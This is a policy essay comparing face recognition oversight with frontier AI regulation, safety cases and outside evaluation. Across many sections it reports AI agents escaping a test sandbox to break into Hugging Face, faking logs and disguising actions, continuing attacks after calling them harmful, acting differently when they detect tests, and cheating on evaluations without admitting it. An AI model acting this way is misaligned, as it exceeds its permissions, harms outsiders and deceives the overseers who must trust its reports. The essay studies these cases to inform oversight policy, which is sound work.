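Bans did not stop all police use of face recognition. MacMillan found that San Francisco's police asked outside agencies for at least five searches after the city's ban, none of which returned a match. A police spokesman admitted that the requests had broken the law, but the department faced no consequences from the city. In Austin, Texas, officers received at least 13 sets of results from a neighbouring town's police, even though Austin had banned both the technology and information obtained from it.

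Some police departments thought they could legally use face recognition results from outside sources despite a ban. The police chief in Northampton, Massachusetts, said officers could use results from other agencies and businesses, but the ACLU's Chad Marlow found no such exception in the city's ban, according to The Markup's *Police Say They Can Use Facial Recognition Despite Bans* (2021). Ricky Burgess, then a Pittsburgh councilman, had predicted this problem and called his own city's ban "window dressing".

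That goes too far if the known figures are close to complete. Agencies in San Diego ran 25,102 searches in one year, compared with San Francisco's five known searches in about four years. Even if San Francisco's police hid many more, the ban probably prevented most of the searches they would otherwise have made.

Conditions also had mixed results. No Virginia police department reported using face recognition in 2023 or 2024, but when the state surveyed them, 3 of 154 said they had used it. Two had withheld their reports to protect investigations, as the law allows, and the third did not know it had to report. Most of the others had no money for the technology or had never considered it, and only a few gave the rules as a reason for not using it. The state was supposed to use the reports to recommend improvements, including on accuracy across demographic groups, but it had no data. The reporting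 duty was due to expire in July 2026.

New Orleans police officers were still sending photographs to Project NOLA in November 2025, seven months after the announced pause, according to emails described by Stanley (2026) in *New Orleans Police Continuing to Use Live Face Recognition Despite City Law*. The department dismissed complaints on the grounds that sending a photograph was not a "use" of face recognition. Stanley presumes the practice has continued since then but acknowledges having no proof.

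A rule that covers only the police's own software is therefore easy to avoid. The rule should also cover requests to other agencies and private groups, and set a penalty, as Virginia does by making an unauthorised search a misdemeanour. Even a complete ban needs a requirement to keep records. San Francisco's five searches became public because the police had to list them in an annual report on surveillance technology. *Provision in Megabill Could Lead to More Surveillance in SF* (Bultman, 2026) reports that the city's legislators were due to consider a bill in July 2026 that would reduce oversight of that technology.

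## Who must show what under frontier AI rules

San Francisco's reporting rule required the police to list their searches but not to prove that face recognition was safe or useful. Most frontier AI laws similarly require developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, but let them decide when to release a model. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* compared nine laws, bills, codes and proposals, and found that the strictest American bills had failed, while milder ones that resembled what companies already did had become law.

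| Regime | Who produces the evidence | How strong it must be | Who judges | What happens meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | The developer describes its precautions; the state must prove any breach | No fixed standard, but the developer must follow its own plan | The developer, then the attorney general and the courts | The developer may release |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | As in California, with a more detailed plan | No fixed standard | The developer, then the state | The developer may release |
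| EU code of practice | The developer, usually with outside evaluators | A justification that the risks are acceptable, by criteria the developer sets | The developer, then the European AI Office | The developer may release, but the European Commission can act later |
| US federal testing | Government testers, if the company gives them access | No published pass mark | The testers assess the model, but the company decides | The developer may release |

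None of the four regimes requires a developer to get an authority's approval before release.

### A duty to publish a plan

SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It covers developers that have used at least 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train a model, but its main duties apply only to large developers, which also had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026) explains that large developers must publish a framework describing how they assess catastrophic risks and protect their models from theft. The framework is legally binding, and a developer that breaks it can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Large developers must also send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks they see in their internal use of models.

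The law sets no standard for how safe a model must be. According to a California Assembly committee analysis, developers only have to explain "whether and how" they manage risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. A developer with a weak plan could therefore comply by following it. Even if the state can prove that a model is dangerous, it can win a penalty only by proving that the developer broke its plan, misled the public or failed to file a report.

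In February 2026 a watchdog group, the Midas Project, accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 when it released its model GPT-5.3 Codex. The group argued that if the rules were unclear, OpenAI should have clarified them before the release. FTC commissioner Andrew Ferguson had reasoned similarly about IntelliVision's vague advertising. The group's founder, Tyler Johnston, told Fortune (2026) that a violation would be especially embarrassing because SB 53 requires so little: "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it.

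New York's RAISE Act is similar but gives developers 72 hours to report a critical incident, compared with California's usual 15 days. Legislators in both states considered requiring developers to hire outside evaluators but dropped the idea. Illinois included that requirement in its law, SB 315. In September 2026 California passed two laws on who may audit AI companies, one of which creates a state registry of auditors by 2029. According to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026), these laws regulate auditors but do not require frontier developers to hire one.

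### The attack that OpenAI did not have to report

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of unreleased models. It ran them as agents, which carry out tasks with little human direction. The agents escaped from an isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, apparently to steal the answers to the test. About 700 agents took part. Mission Local reported that Jonathan Snow, a Californian emergency official, told legislators that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53.

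*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) explains why. California, New York and Illinois define four kinds of critical safety incident in identical words, and three of them require actual harm, such as an injury. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, but the deception must happen outside a test designed to provoke it and must show a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The attack injured nobody and did limited financial damage, so Arnold and Llerena think the higher risk would be the hardest condition to meet.

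They object that this reverses the purpose of reporting, because officials need a report to find out whether the risk has increased. The developer holds nearly all the evidence on that question and is also the first to judge whether it has to report, and an honest developer could easily decide that it doesn't.

OpenAI disclosed the attack voluntarily and let two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, investigate. It let them examine only 18 days of activity in June and July, although it had noticed irregularities in May. The investigators also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked. Clearview's panel on face recognition had a similar weakness, since the company influenced what the panel tested. METR and Redwood still published embarrassing findings, including that agents had faked parts of their activity logs.

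In August OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* notes that the company had not supported the law until Governor Newsom signed it. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reports that in September Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new safety plans, reviving parts of SB 1047, the stricter bill he vetoed in 2024.

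### Europe's duty to justify a release

The EU comes closer to making developers show that a model is safe. Its AI Act requires them to evaluate their most powerful models, reduce serious risks, report incidents and maintain cybersecurity. These duties generally apply to models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The code of practice sets out one way to comply. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed its safety chapter. Meta has not, so it must show that it complies in another way.

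Under the code, a developer must send the European AI Office a report on a new model, justifying why the remaining risks are acceptable. This puts the burden of proof on the developer, which has to make that case even if it has found no problem. But the developer also largely sets the standard of proof, because it defines which risks count as acceptable.

The code also requires independent outside evaluators and recommends giving evaluation teams at least 20 business days with a model before release. A developer can skip the outside evaluation if the new model is similar to one already considered safe enough, or if it can't find qualified evaluators. The first exception may make sense for small updates, but someone has to check that the update is small.

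The European Commission was due to start enforcing these duties in August 2026. It does not approve models in advance, but Article 93 of the AI Act lets it ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall one. The code's incident rules are broader than California's. Signatories must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days, even if nobody is hurt.

### Voluntary tests in Washington

In spring 2026 the White House considered a much stricter rule. Anthropic had restricted the release of Mythos, a model that could find thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own. Kevin Hassett, a senior economic adviser to President Trump, said the government was studying a process for releasing such models only "after they've been proven safe". The executive order that followed in June merely invited companies to give the government access before release.

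The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of NIST, runs the tests and has agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. As in the face recognition test of 2000, a company that expects a bad result can decline to take part, and a bad result does not by itself stop a sale.

In practice, the government has more power than the order suggests. On 12 June it used export controls to block people who were not US citizens from using Mythos and another Anthropic model, Fable. A company may find it hard to refuse a test from a government that can cut off its foreign customers. The order's framework is also voluntary, yet Conner reports that officials had begun in effect to license models under unpublished rules.

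The administration also wants to stop states from setting their own rules. An executive order of December 2025 created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and in March 2026 the White House recommended a federal law that would override them. If Congress passed such a law without adding duties of its own, developers in the United States would no longer have to publish or follow a safety plan unless another law or a contract required it.

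### Rule it out or protect against it

Some developers have adopted stricter rules for themselves. The developer names a dangerous ability, such as helping an amateur build a biological weapon, and tests whether a new model has it. The developer can release the model with ordinary safeguards only if the tests clearly rule the ability out. Otherwise, even if the results are inconclusive, it must apply stronger safeguards before release.

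Anthropic applied this rule in May 2025, as *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* explains. The company had not established that its model Claude Opus 4 could give dangerous help with weapons, but it could no longer rule this out, as it had for earlier models. It released the model with tighter security against theft and with filters aimed at chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

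Such a rule still needs a standard of proof. If testers try 100 times to get dangerous help from a model and fail every time, they can be 95% confident only that the success rate is below about 3%. At a 3% rate, 10,000 similar attempts by the public would produce about 300 successes. Whether 100 attempts are enough depends on how bad one success would be and on whether real attackers would try harder than the testers.

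OpenAI's rules also have levels that trigger stronger safeguards. According to Fortune (2026), the company said in August 2026 that its upcoming model Astra had reached the critical level for cyberattacks, and it paused some internal work on the model until stronger security was in place. It also stopped one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks. Applying the rule before release was important because the models that attacked Hugging Face had done so during internal testing.

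In both cases the company set the danger level, ran the tests and interpreted the results. A company that follows such a rule risks falling behind one that doesn't. A Google DeepMind employee asked, "Do you think xAI would ever slow down voluntarily?" The employee wanted the government to slow the race.

### Safety cases

A safety case puts the developer's whole argument in one document. It contains a main claim about a stated use, smaller claims that together support it, evidence for each smaller claim, and a list of assumptions. In *Safety Cases*, Clymer, Gabrieli, Krueger and colleagues (2024) sort the arguments a developer might make about an AI model into four kinds: the model cannot cause a catastrophe, outside controls would stop it, it would behave well even if it could do harm, or trustworthy AI advisers have judged it safe.

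Suppose OpenAI had written a safety case for its July test. The parts below are invented, but the last column describes what happened.

| Claim | Evidence the developer could offer | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| The agents cannot reach the internet | Experts tried to break out and failed | The agents found a previously unknown flaw |
| If they get out, staff will notice in time | Staff staged escapes, and the monitors caught them | OpenAI said it learned of the attack from Hugging Face, days later |

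A safety case makes the weakest point of a developer's argument easier to challenge. Suppose the developer estimates a 1% chance that an AI agent escapes and a 10% chance that monitors miss the escape. Multiplying these gives a 0.1% chance of an unnoticed escape, which is correct only if the two failures are independent. An agent clever enough to escape may also be good at fooling the monitors, in which case the chance is closer to 1%.

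The number of agents matters too, as the length of a watchlist does in face recognition. If each of 1,200 agents independently has a one-in-a-thousand chance of finding a way out, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 70%. A developer that tested only one agent at a time could honestly report a very low risk.

The main criticism of safety cases is that a company writing its own will argue towards approval. The engineer Nancy Leveson made this point in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011). People asked to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is, and she wanted them to look for ways it could be unsafe. In 2006, a British military aircraft, a Nimrod, exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board, even though it had a safety case. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official inquiry, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009)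 that the case had missed key dangers, partly because the people involved assumed the aircraft was safe anyway after decades of flying.

The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, who helped write the EU code, makes the same complaint, saying that companies should not "grade their own homework". Safety cases are still useful, because a reviewer can use even a biased argument to find which assumptions to check. But someone outside the company has to be paid to look for the best argument against release, and a regulator needs the power to reject the case. The EU's model reports resemble safety cases, but a developer does not have to wait for the AI Office to accept its report. California and New York do not require safety cases at all.

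### Decisions in autumn 2026

| Decision | Who had to show what | Who judged |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI, that the model met the company's standards | OpenAI |
| Anthropic slows its work | Anthropic, that its filters were good enough for new releases | Anthropic |
| Paris Call | Developers, through outside tests "where appropriate" | Apparently the developers, since the call names no limits |
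| Sanders–Casar bill | Nobody could win permission for superintelligence by proving it safe | Congress, in advance |
| California sues OpenAI | The state, that OpenAI broke the law | A court |

Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) reports that OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model does what its developer intends. This shows that a company can take on the burden of proof and withhold its own model, even when that means giving up a planned release. But outsiders cannot tell whether another developer would have released the same model, because each developer sets its own standard.

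In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had put off training its next model by at least six weeks and would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable. The company also paused general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. Only this pause depends on evidence. The 14-day wait gives staff time to look for problems, but its length doesn't depend on what they find. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days.

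Six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call in November, including France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026) reports that the call sets no deadlines or common limits on risk. A promise to test "where appropriate" puts little burden on a developer that can decide when a test is appropriate.

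At the other extreme, the bill by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would outlaw superintelligence and any system with certain "precursor" traits, and would pause the development of advanced AI. No test result would lift the ban on superintelligence, just as none would lift San Francisco's ban on police face recognition. A developer could still argue that its model lacked the listed traits, so much would depend on how the law defined them. *Bernie Sanders' "Superintelligence" Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (Reason, 2026) argues that the definitions cover existing systems. Congress has not passed the bill.

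California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November over the Hugging Face attack. His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on general laws against unfair business practices and public nuisances, not on SB 53. It calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards.

California has to prove its allegations against OpenAI, but OpenAI holds most of the evidence. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the company admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing but had publicly disclosed only 27 incidents. According to the complaint, OpenAI answered subpoenas with little more than blog posts, public information and redacted messages. People arrested after a face recognition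 match have the same problem when the police hold the records, but a state attorney general has far more power to demand evidence.

OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit seemed to single out the company for a problem that every major AI lab had identified, and that OpenAI had since published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The first point may be a fair complaint about selective enforcement, but it doesn't help OpenAI argue that the attack was unforeseeable, because OpenAI should have prepared for a problem that every major lab knew about.

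The penalties alone would hardly deter a company of OpenAI's size. The state wants $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants. If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation, the total would be $400,000. A court might count violations differently, for example by the number of misleading statements. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations and to change its practices, which could cost much more.

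Four days before California sued, a coalition of advocacy groups asked a court to halt further development at five leading AI companies, according to LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026). The groups want roughly what the Sanders–Casar bill would impose, but as plaintiffs they must first make their case to a judge.

### The case for lighter duties

When California debated SB 1047 in 2024, eight of the state's members of Congress told Governor Newsom that the dangers behind it were "hypothetical". The bill would have required annual outside audits and a way to shut models down. Its author, Scott Wiener, believes it would have covered the Hugging Face attack and says of those who dismissed the risk, "we were right, and the critics were wrong". The attack disproved the claim that models breaking out of a developer's control was science fiction, but it did not show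 that a model would cause mass deaths, the main danger the bill addressed.

Newsom gave a different reason for his veto, writing that a law aimed only at the largest models could "give the public a false sense of security" because smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. This is a good argument against relying on size alone. But SB 53, which he signed a year later, has the same weakness, because it also uses a size threshold and adds a minimum revenue for its main duties.

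California's emergency office defended the narrow reporting rule to Mission Local, saying that the law was never meant to make "every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". But a rule could cover a model that escapes its developer's control and breaks into another company, and still leave out stolen laptops and other trivial incidents that would waste officials' time.

The Business Software Alliance, an industry group, opposed California's auditing laws because national and international standards were still developing and a separate state system could add to the confusion. Ro Khanna, one of the eight members of Congress, does not regret opposing SB 1047 and says "the better way to regulate it is at the federal level". A single national rule would be simpler for developers, and a state cannot do much about models built elsewhere. But Congress has not passed a national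 rule, and developers may release models while it debates.

Newsom's spokeswoman, Tara Gallegos, answered critics by saying that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". Starting with light duties and adding to them is reasonable if officials can see what is going wrong. But in August, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying" with the law.

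## Which face recognition lessons hold for frontier AI

Most frontier AI rules let developers judge their own evidence, so buyers and regulators need to know how much to trust that evidence. Some lessons from the face recognition disputes apply almost unchanged to frontier models, but others depend on features unique to face recognition.

### High scores and performance in use

Visionics' software did well on clear photographs and badly in Ybor City. A language model's equivalent of the photograph test is a benchmark, a fixed set of questions. Developers usually report how often the model answers correctly on one try. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) measured how often models answer easy questions correctly every time. They wrote 136 groups of four closely related questions, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them, and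 asked 18 models each question six times. They then estimated how often a model would get all four questions in a group right on four tries each, or 16 tries in all.

| Model | Right on one try | Right at least once in 16 tries | Right on all 16 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 100% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 100% | 80.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 99.3% | 63.0% |
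| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 98.8% | 18.6% |

The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on one try, but on average they answered only 86% correctly on all 16 tries. If GPT-6.2 Astra's errors had been random, it would have answered only about 70% of questions correctly on all 16 tries. It did better because it mostly failed the same few questions every time. A buyer can plan around such errors once it knows which questions cause them.

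These figures probably overstate everyday error rates, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had got wrong while they were writing the test. The study also didn't measure how consistent people are, though people who answered the original question in each group a single time were right 91% of the time.

Stronger evidence about behaviour in use comes from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models. During one of its cybersecurity tests in July 2026, Anthropic's model Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a software project whose maintainer was not involved in the test. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated replay of the situation. The researchers added up to 16 pieces of information to the model's working notes, indicating that the maintainer was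 a real outsider and that the model was on the real internet. When asked, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would be harmful and outside its task once its notes contained about four of these. But when it resumed the task, it continued the attack in every run, even with all 16.

A test of questions and answers would have given the wrong impression of Mythos 5, and six of the seven models in this experiment often attacked after giving similar answers. An earlier version of Mythos had a related problem. Its most worrying behaviour appeared only when Anthropic's staff were already using it under monitoring, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*.

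The lesson that test scores don't predict performance in use therefore holds for frontier AI. The gap between the two may also be harder to close than in face recognition, where testers can imitate bad lighting and old photographs. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that safety training carries over poorly from answering questions to long, difficult tasks, but they lacked the information about Anthropic's training needed to check this.

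### What takes the place of the threshold

Just as a face recognition result depends on the threshold, a frontier model's result depends on its instructions, its tools, the number of attempts, how long it reasons and which safeguards are on. Longer reasoning raised Gemini 4 Carbon's score on all 16 tries from 63% to 81%, but made almost no difference to Gemini 4 Neon's. A buyer therefore can't use one model's results to predict how another will respond to a different setting.

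The number of attempts matters even more. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite succeeds with 99% of the question groups if one correct answer is enough and with 19% if every answer must be correct. A clerk who relies on a model needs to know how often every answer is correct, but someone who fears that a model could help build a weapon needs to know how often at least one is, because one success may be enough. A developer could mislead people with true figures by reporting the "at least once" rate for useful abilities and the "every time" rate for dangerous ones.

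Testers also have to decide how to count refusals. Claude Opus 5.5 refused to answer 1.6% of the time, although the questions were harmless. Kelly and colleagues counted these refusals as failures. Counting them as correct would have raised its score on all 16 tries from 63.0% to 67.4%. Their choice makes more sense for a buyer who needs an answer than for someone who wants to know what the model can do.

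Instructions can have a large effect too. When Järviniemi and colleagues added to Mythos 5's notes an explicit order not to attack, attacks fell from every run to 3 of 25. A government still could not rely on the instruction alone.

The July incidents led to a dispute about settings, much like the one over Amazon's threshold. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions affecting real people or organisations in 9 of the institute's 43 runs. The institute had deliberately allowed internet access, and Anthropic's usual cybersecurity safeguards were off. Dunton's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* (2026) notes that neither of the two models involved was on sale in the configuration the institute tested. Thallam's *With Mythos, a Fable as Old as Time* (2026) argues that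 such failures came from faulty test environments, not from models outsmarting their keepers, and that years-old cybersecurity standards would have prevented them.

Thallam is right that better environments would have protected the victims, and the 9 in 43 figure does not describe the product customers could buy. The tasks can also contribute to misbehaviour. In ExploitGym, the benchmark OpenAI's agents were working on when they attacked Hugging Face, an estimated 30% to 40% of the target programs had no permitted solution, which gave the agents a reason to look for ways to cheat.

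But the environment can explain only part of the behavior. In a later simulation of 100 scenarios, eight models faced the same kinds of temptation. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in 32%, while Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 never did. The lesson that settings decide results still holds, but testers have to report many more settings for a frontier model than for a camera system.

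### What outside evaluators could see

In August 2026, two METR employees and one from Redwood Research published their investigation of OpenAI's agents. The UK institute's staff had a different kind of access in their later study of Mythos 5.

| | METR and Redwood Research | UK AI Security Institute |
|---|---|---|
| Who ran the original test | OpenAI | The institute |
| Records | About 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million message board entries | The institute's own transcripts |
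| The models' written reasoning | Yes | Yes |
| New experiments on the main model | No | Yes, in simulations |
| Information about training | Outside the agreed scope | Too little to explain the behaviour |

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, describe the terms of their investigation in unusual detail. OpenAI requested one of the seven agreed questions, which was whether the benchmark had contributed to the misbehaviour. It could remove any non-public information from the report except the general terms. The investigators took no payment, and wrote that they had disclosed any removal important to their conclusions.

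The investigators had planned to spend two days at OpenAI but stayed for six because the first sets of data had gaps. They started with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected. A simple search later produced 1,196, and they substantially revised their report. If they had left after two days, they would have published a much weaker account.

Three people had far too much material to read themselves, so they relied on AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol. That model had taken part in the attack, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. Face recognition testers never had this problem, because they could score a vendor's software with a simple program of their own.

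The outside investigators also could not examine how the behaviour had arisen in training. OpenAI could, and according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the company found evidence that its training may have accidentally reinforced some of the behaviour by rewarding models that succeeded through unintended methods. The finding is plausible and unflattering to OpenAI, but the outside investigators did not check it.

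Most evaluators get less access than this. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) found that outside evaluators get inconsistent access, often receive information they can't verify, and have days rather than weeks to work. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) adds that they often see only a model's outputs, and only if the developer allows it.

An outside review can also expose mistakes before the reviewers start. In July 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents in which its models had broken into outsiders' systems. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company found a fourth only while collecting transcripts for METR.

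This lesson holds only in part. Sellers still should not run the only test, but independent testers now need the developer's help. Buolamwini and Gebru could do the tests for *Gender Shades* with photographs and a public interface. No number of questions through a public interface would have revealed what OpenAI had rewarded in training. The developer therefore has to hand over records as well as allow tests, and a law or contract should set the terms before anything goes wrong.

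### Models that recognise a test

The airports' method of sending volunteers past the cameras worked because the software compared a volunteer's face the same way as anyone else's. An AI model, however, can detect signs of a test and behave differently.

In just 2% of the simulated runs, Mythos 5 wrote in its reasoning that its behaviour might be under test. Newer Anthropic models did so much more often and attacked much less. Mythos 5.1, for example, tried to deliver malicious code in 0.3% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell whether the improvement came from better training or a better ability to spot tests. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about the cause.

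A test can also overstate the risk, because a model that treats its victims as imaginary may attack more readily than it would in real life. GPT-6 Astra wrote in 89% of runs that the results of its actions were fabricated, so its 32% attack rate could be too high.

The lesson that a staged trial at the buyer's site predicts later behaviour does not hold for models that can detect that they are being tested. This strengthens the case for putting the burden of proof on developers, who can compare a model's test behaviour with records of ordinary use and examine its internal workings. Outsiders rarely can do either. But developers cannot meet the burden with behavioural tests alone. A regulator that accepted a passed test as proof would favour models that are good at detecting tests.

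### Harms without a base rate

To estimate what share of a camera system's alarms would be right, the police needed to know roughly how many wanted people walked past. Nobody has a comparable number for the gravest AI harms. The incidents at Anthropic and the UK institute give very different rates, depending on what one divides by:

| Unauthorised actions or break-ins | Among | Rate |
|---|---|---|
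| 9 | The institute's 43 runs of Mythos 5 | 21% |
| 3 | About 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which Anthropic thought its models might have had internet access | 1 in 47,000 |
| 4 | About 481 million transcripts of many kinds | 1 in 120 million |

None of these figures is the probability that a customer needs. The 481 million transcripts came from many kinds of work, much of it unrelated to cybersecurity. All four of Anthropic's incidents occurred in tests by one partner, which had mistakenly connected the models to the internet.

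AI has never caused some harms, such as mass deaths, so testers have no past cases to count. To be 95% confident that a model causes disaster in fewer than one task in a million, they would need to run about three million realistic tasks without a disaster. Even a rate of one in a million could produce a thousand disasters over a billion tasks.

Developers therefore cannot prove by measurement that catastrophe is sufficiently unlikely. They can more easily show that a model lacks the access it would need to do great damage, or that a failure of one safeguard would not disable the others. Because grave harms are rare, it makes sense to ask developers for this kind of evidence rather than move the burden of proof to critics, who have even less data.

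### Many uses and no answer key

Tampa could have written a contract for one task, but nobody can list everything people will do with a general-purpose model. Results on one kind of task are also weak evidence about another. Gemini 4 Hydrogen answered correctly on all 16 tries for 93% of the mathematical and rule-following question groups but only 48% of those about images. Järviniemi and colleagues likewise warn that their findings may not apply outside cybersecurity.

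No developer could prove that a model is safe and effective for every use. The burden of proof becomes manageable if the developer has to prove claims that matter in almost every use, such as that the model stays within its permissions, and whoever deploys the model tests it for their particular job. A developer that advertises the model for that job should also need evidence that it is suitable.

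Testers may also lack a reliable answer key. An identity check usually settles whether a face recognition match was right, but experts can disagree about a difficult scientific question. The encyclopedia article *Humanity's Last Exam* describes a 2025 FutureHouse investigation of the benchmark of that name, which suggested that around 30% of the answers to its text-only chemistry and biology questions could be wrong. The benchmark's makers partly replicated the finding. If 30% of the key is wrong, a model that knows every true answer scores only 70% on those questions. Even among 251 question groups that people found easy, Kelly and colleagues discarded 115 because of ambiguous questions, wrong answers in the key or similar flaws.

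A developer therefore can't use a score to prove that a model gives good policy advice. But it can prove claims about forbidden actions, because a record of the model's actions either contains an unauthorised connection or doesn't. The record has to come from a system that the model cannot alter, since about 7% of the transcripts in the OpenAI investigation contained actions that agents had disguised. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five models the UK institute tested cheated on cybersecurity tasks and that most would not admit it, so asking the model can't replace the record.

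### Versions that change within weeks

The rule that a score applies only to the version tested holds for frontier AI, and matters more than it did for face recognition. Kelly and colleagues had tested 18 models by November 2026, and 16 of those came out after they finished the questions in late July. One older model was no longer available by the time of the test because Google had redirected its users to a newer one.

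Outside investigators can hardly keep up with new models. METR and Redwood Research published their findings four weeks after agreeing on terms with OpenAI, which was fast for such a complicated incident but slow compared with how often companies release new models.

Developers know when a model will change and can run an automatic test before the change reaches customers, which strengthens the case for putting the burden of proof on them. Humanity's First Exam needs only 3,264 answers per model, whereas an airport trial needs volunteers and weeks of work. But long tasks like those in the July incidents take more time to test, so a developer that releases models very quickly may have to slow down to meet the burden.

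### Does the comparison mislead?

One could object that face recognition is a narrow tool. It only compares faces, its mistakes are easy to define, and it does not look for ways around its restrictions. An official who learned from face recognition might demand a single error rate from an AI developer, receive one, and feel safer than they should.

The best reply is that face recognition had a known task only in the laboratory. Tampa's officials kept adding uses for it, and New Orleans police went from searching photographs to receiving live alerts. The disputes were also mostly about who held the records, who chose the settings and who could publish the results. Those disputes come from the interests of sellers and buyers, and a more complicated product makes them worse.

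This reply supports the lessons about who should provide evidence and when, but not every method of measurement. The objection is right about staged trials and base rates. The ordinary computer security standards that Thallam recommends are a better guide to controlling what an agent can access than the history of face recognition.

### A purchase claim for an AI agent

Suppose a state licensing department wants an AI agent to check 500 applications a day to renew business licences. It could adapt the agreement that Tampa never asked Visionics to sign. The numbers are again examples.

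| Part of the claim | What the agreement could state | Who must show it |
|---|---|---|
| Task | The agent checks applications and drafts decisions, and an official makes each decision | The department |
| Access | A copy of the licence records, with no internet, e-mail or passwords for other systems | The department, after outside experts have tried to break out |
| Version and settings | The exact model, instructions, tools, reasoning effort and safeguards | The developer |
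| Reliability | The agent handles at least 280 of 300 old applications correctly on all four tries | The developer, in a test that an outside evaluator runs |
| Permissions | No unauthorised action in 3,000 varied test applications | The developer, in the same test |
| Training | Whether training rewarded the model for getting around restrictions, with supporting records | The developer |
| Records | Logs that the agent cannot alter and the evaluator can read | The department |
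| Publication | The evaluator publishes the results without needing the developer's approval | Both, by signing |
| Stopping rule | The department switches the agent off after any unauthorised action, after any untested change, or after six months without a new approval | The department |

The agent stays off until the developer and the department have each shown what they are responsible for showing. If the agent handles 280 of the 300 old applications correctly every time, the department can be 95% confident that it would do so for more than 90% of similar ones. Two officials should agree on the right answers beforehand, because the original decisions may be wrong.

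Some of the 3,000 test applications should be impossible to complete within the rules, for example because a necessary document is in a system that the agent is not allowed to enter. In those cases, the agent should stop and tell an official. Impossible tasks contributed to the attack on Hugging Face, so a test without them would miss an important danger.

With no unauthorised actions in 3,000 applications, the department can be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.1%. At 500 applications a day, that could still mean one unauthorised action every two days. This would be unacceptable if the agent could change tax records but tolerable if it could only damage a copy that the department can restore, so the limits on access protect the public more than the test does.

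The agent might recognise the test applications, so the department should next run it for a month on real ones, which contain fewer signs of a test. During that month, officials should work as usual and ignore the agent's drafts. If the developer wants to replace the model during the contract, it should keep the old version available until the new one has passed the same tests.

A small department may find all this too expensive, but a state could pay for one evaluation and share the results among departments that use the same version and settings. Each department would still have to check its own access limits and applications.

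Even a month of perfect performance would not prove that the agent can safely have more power. A model that behaves well with a copy of the records might behave differently if it could issue licences or enter other systems. The department should treat each extension of access as a new purchase, with a new claim and a new test.
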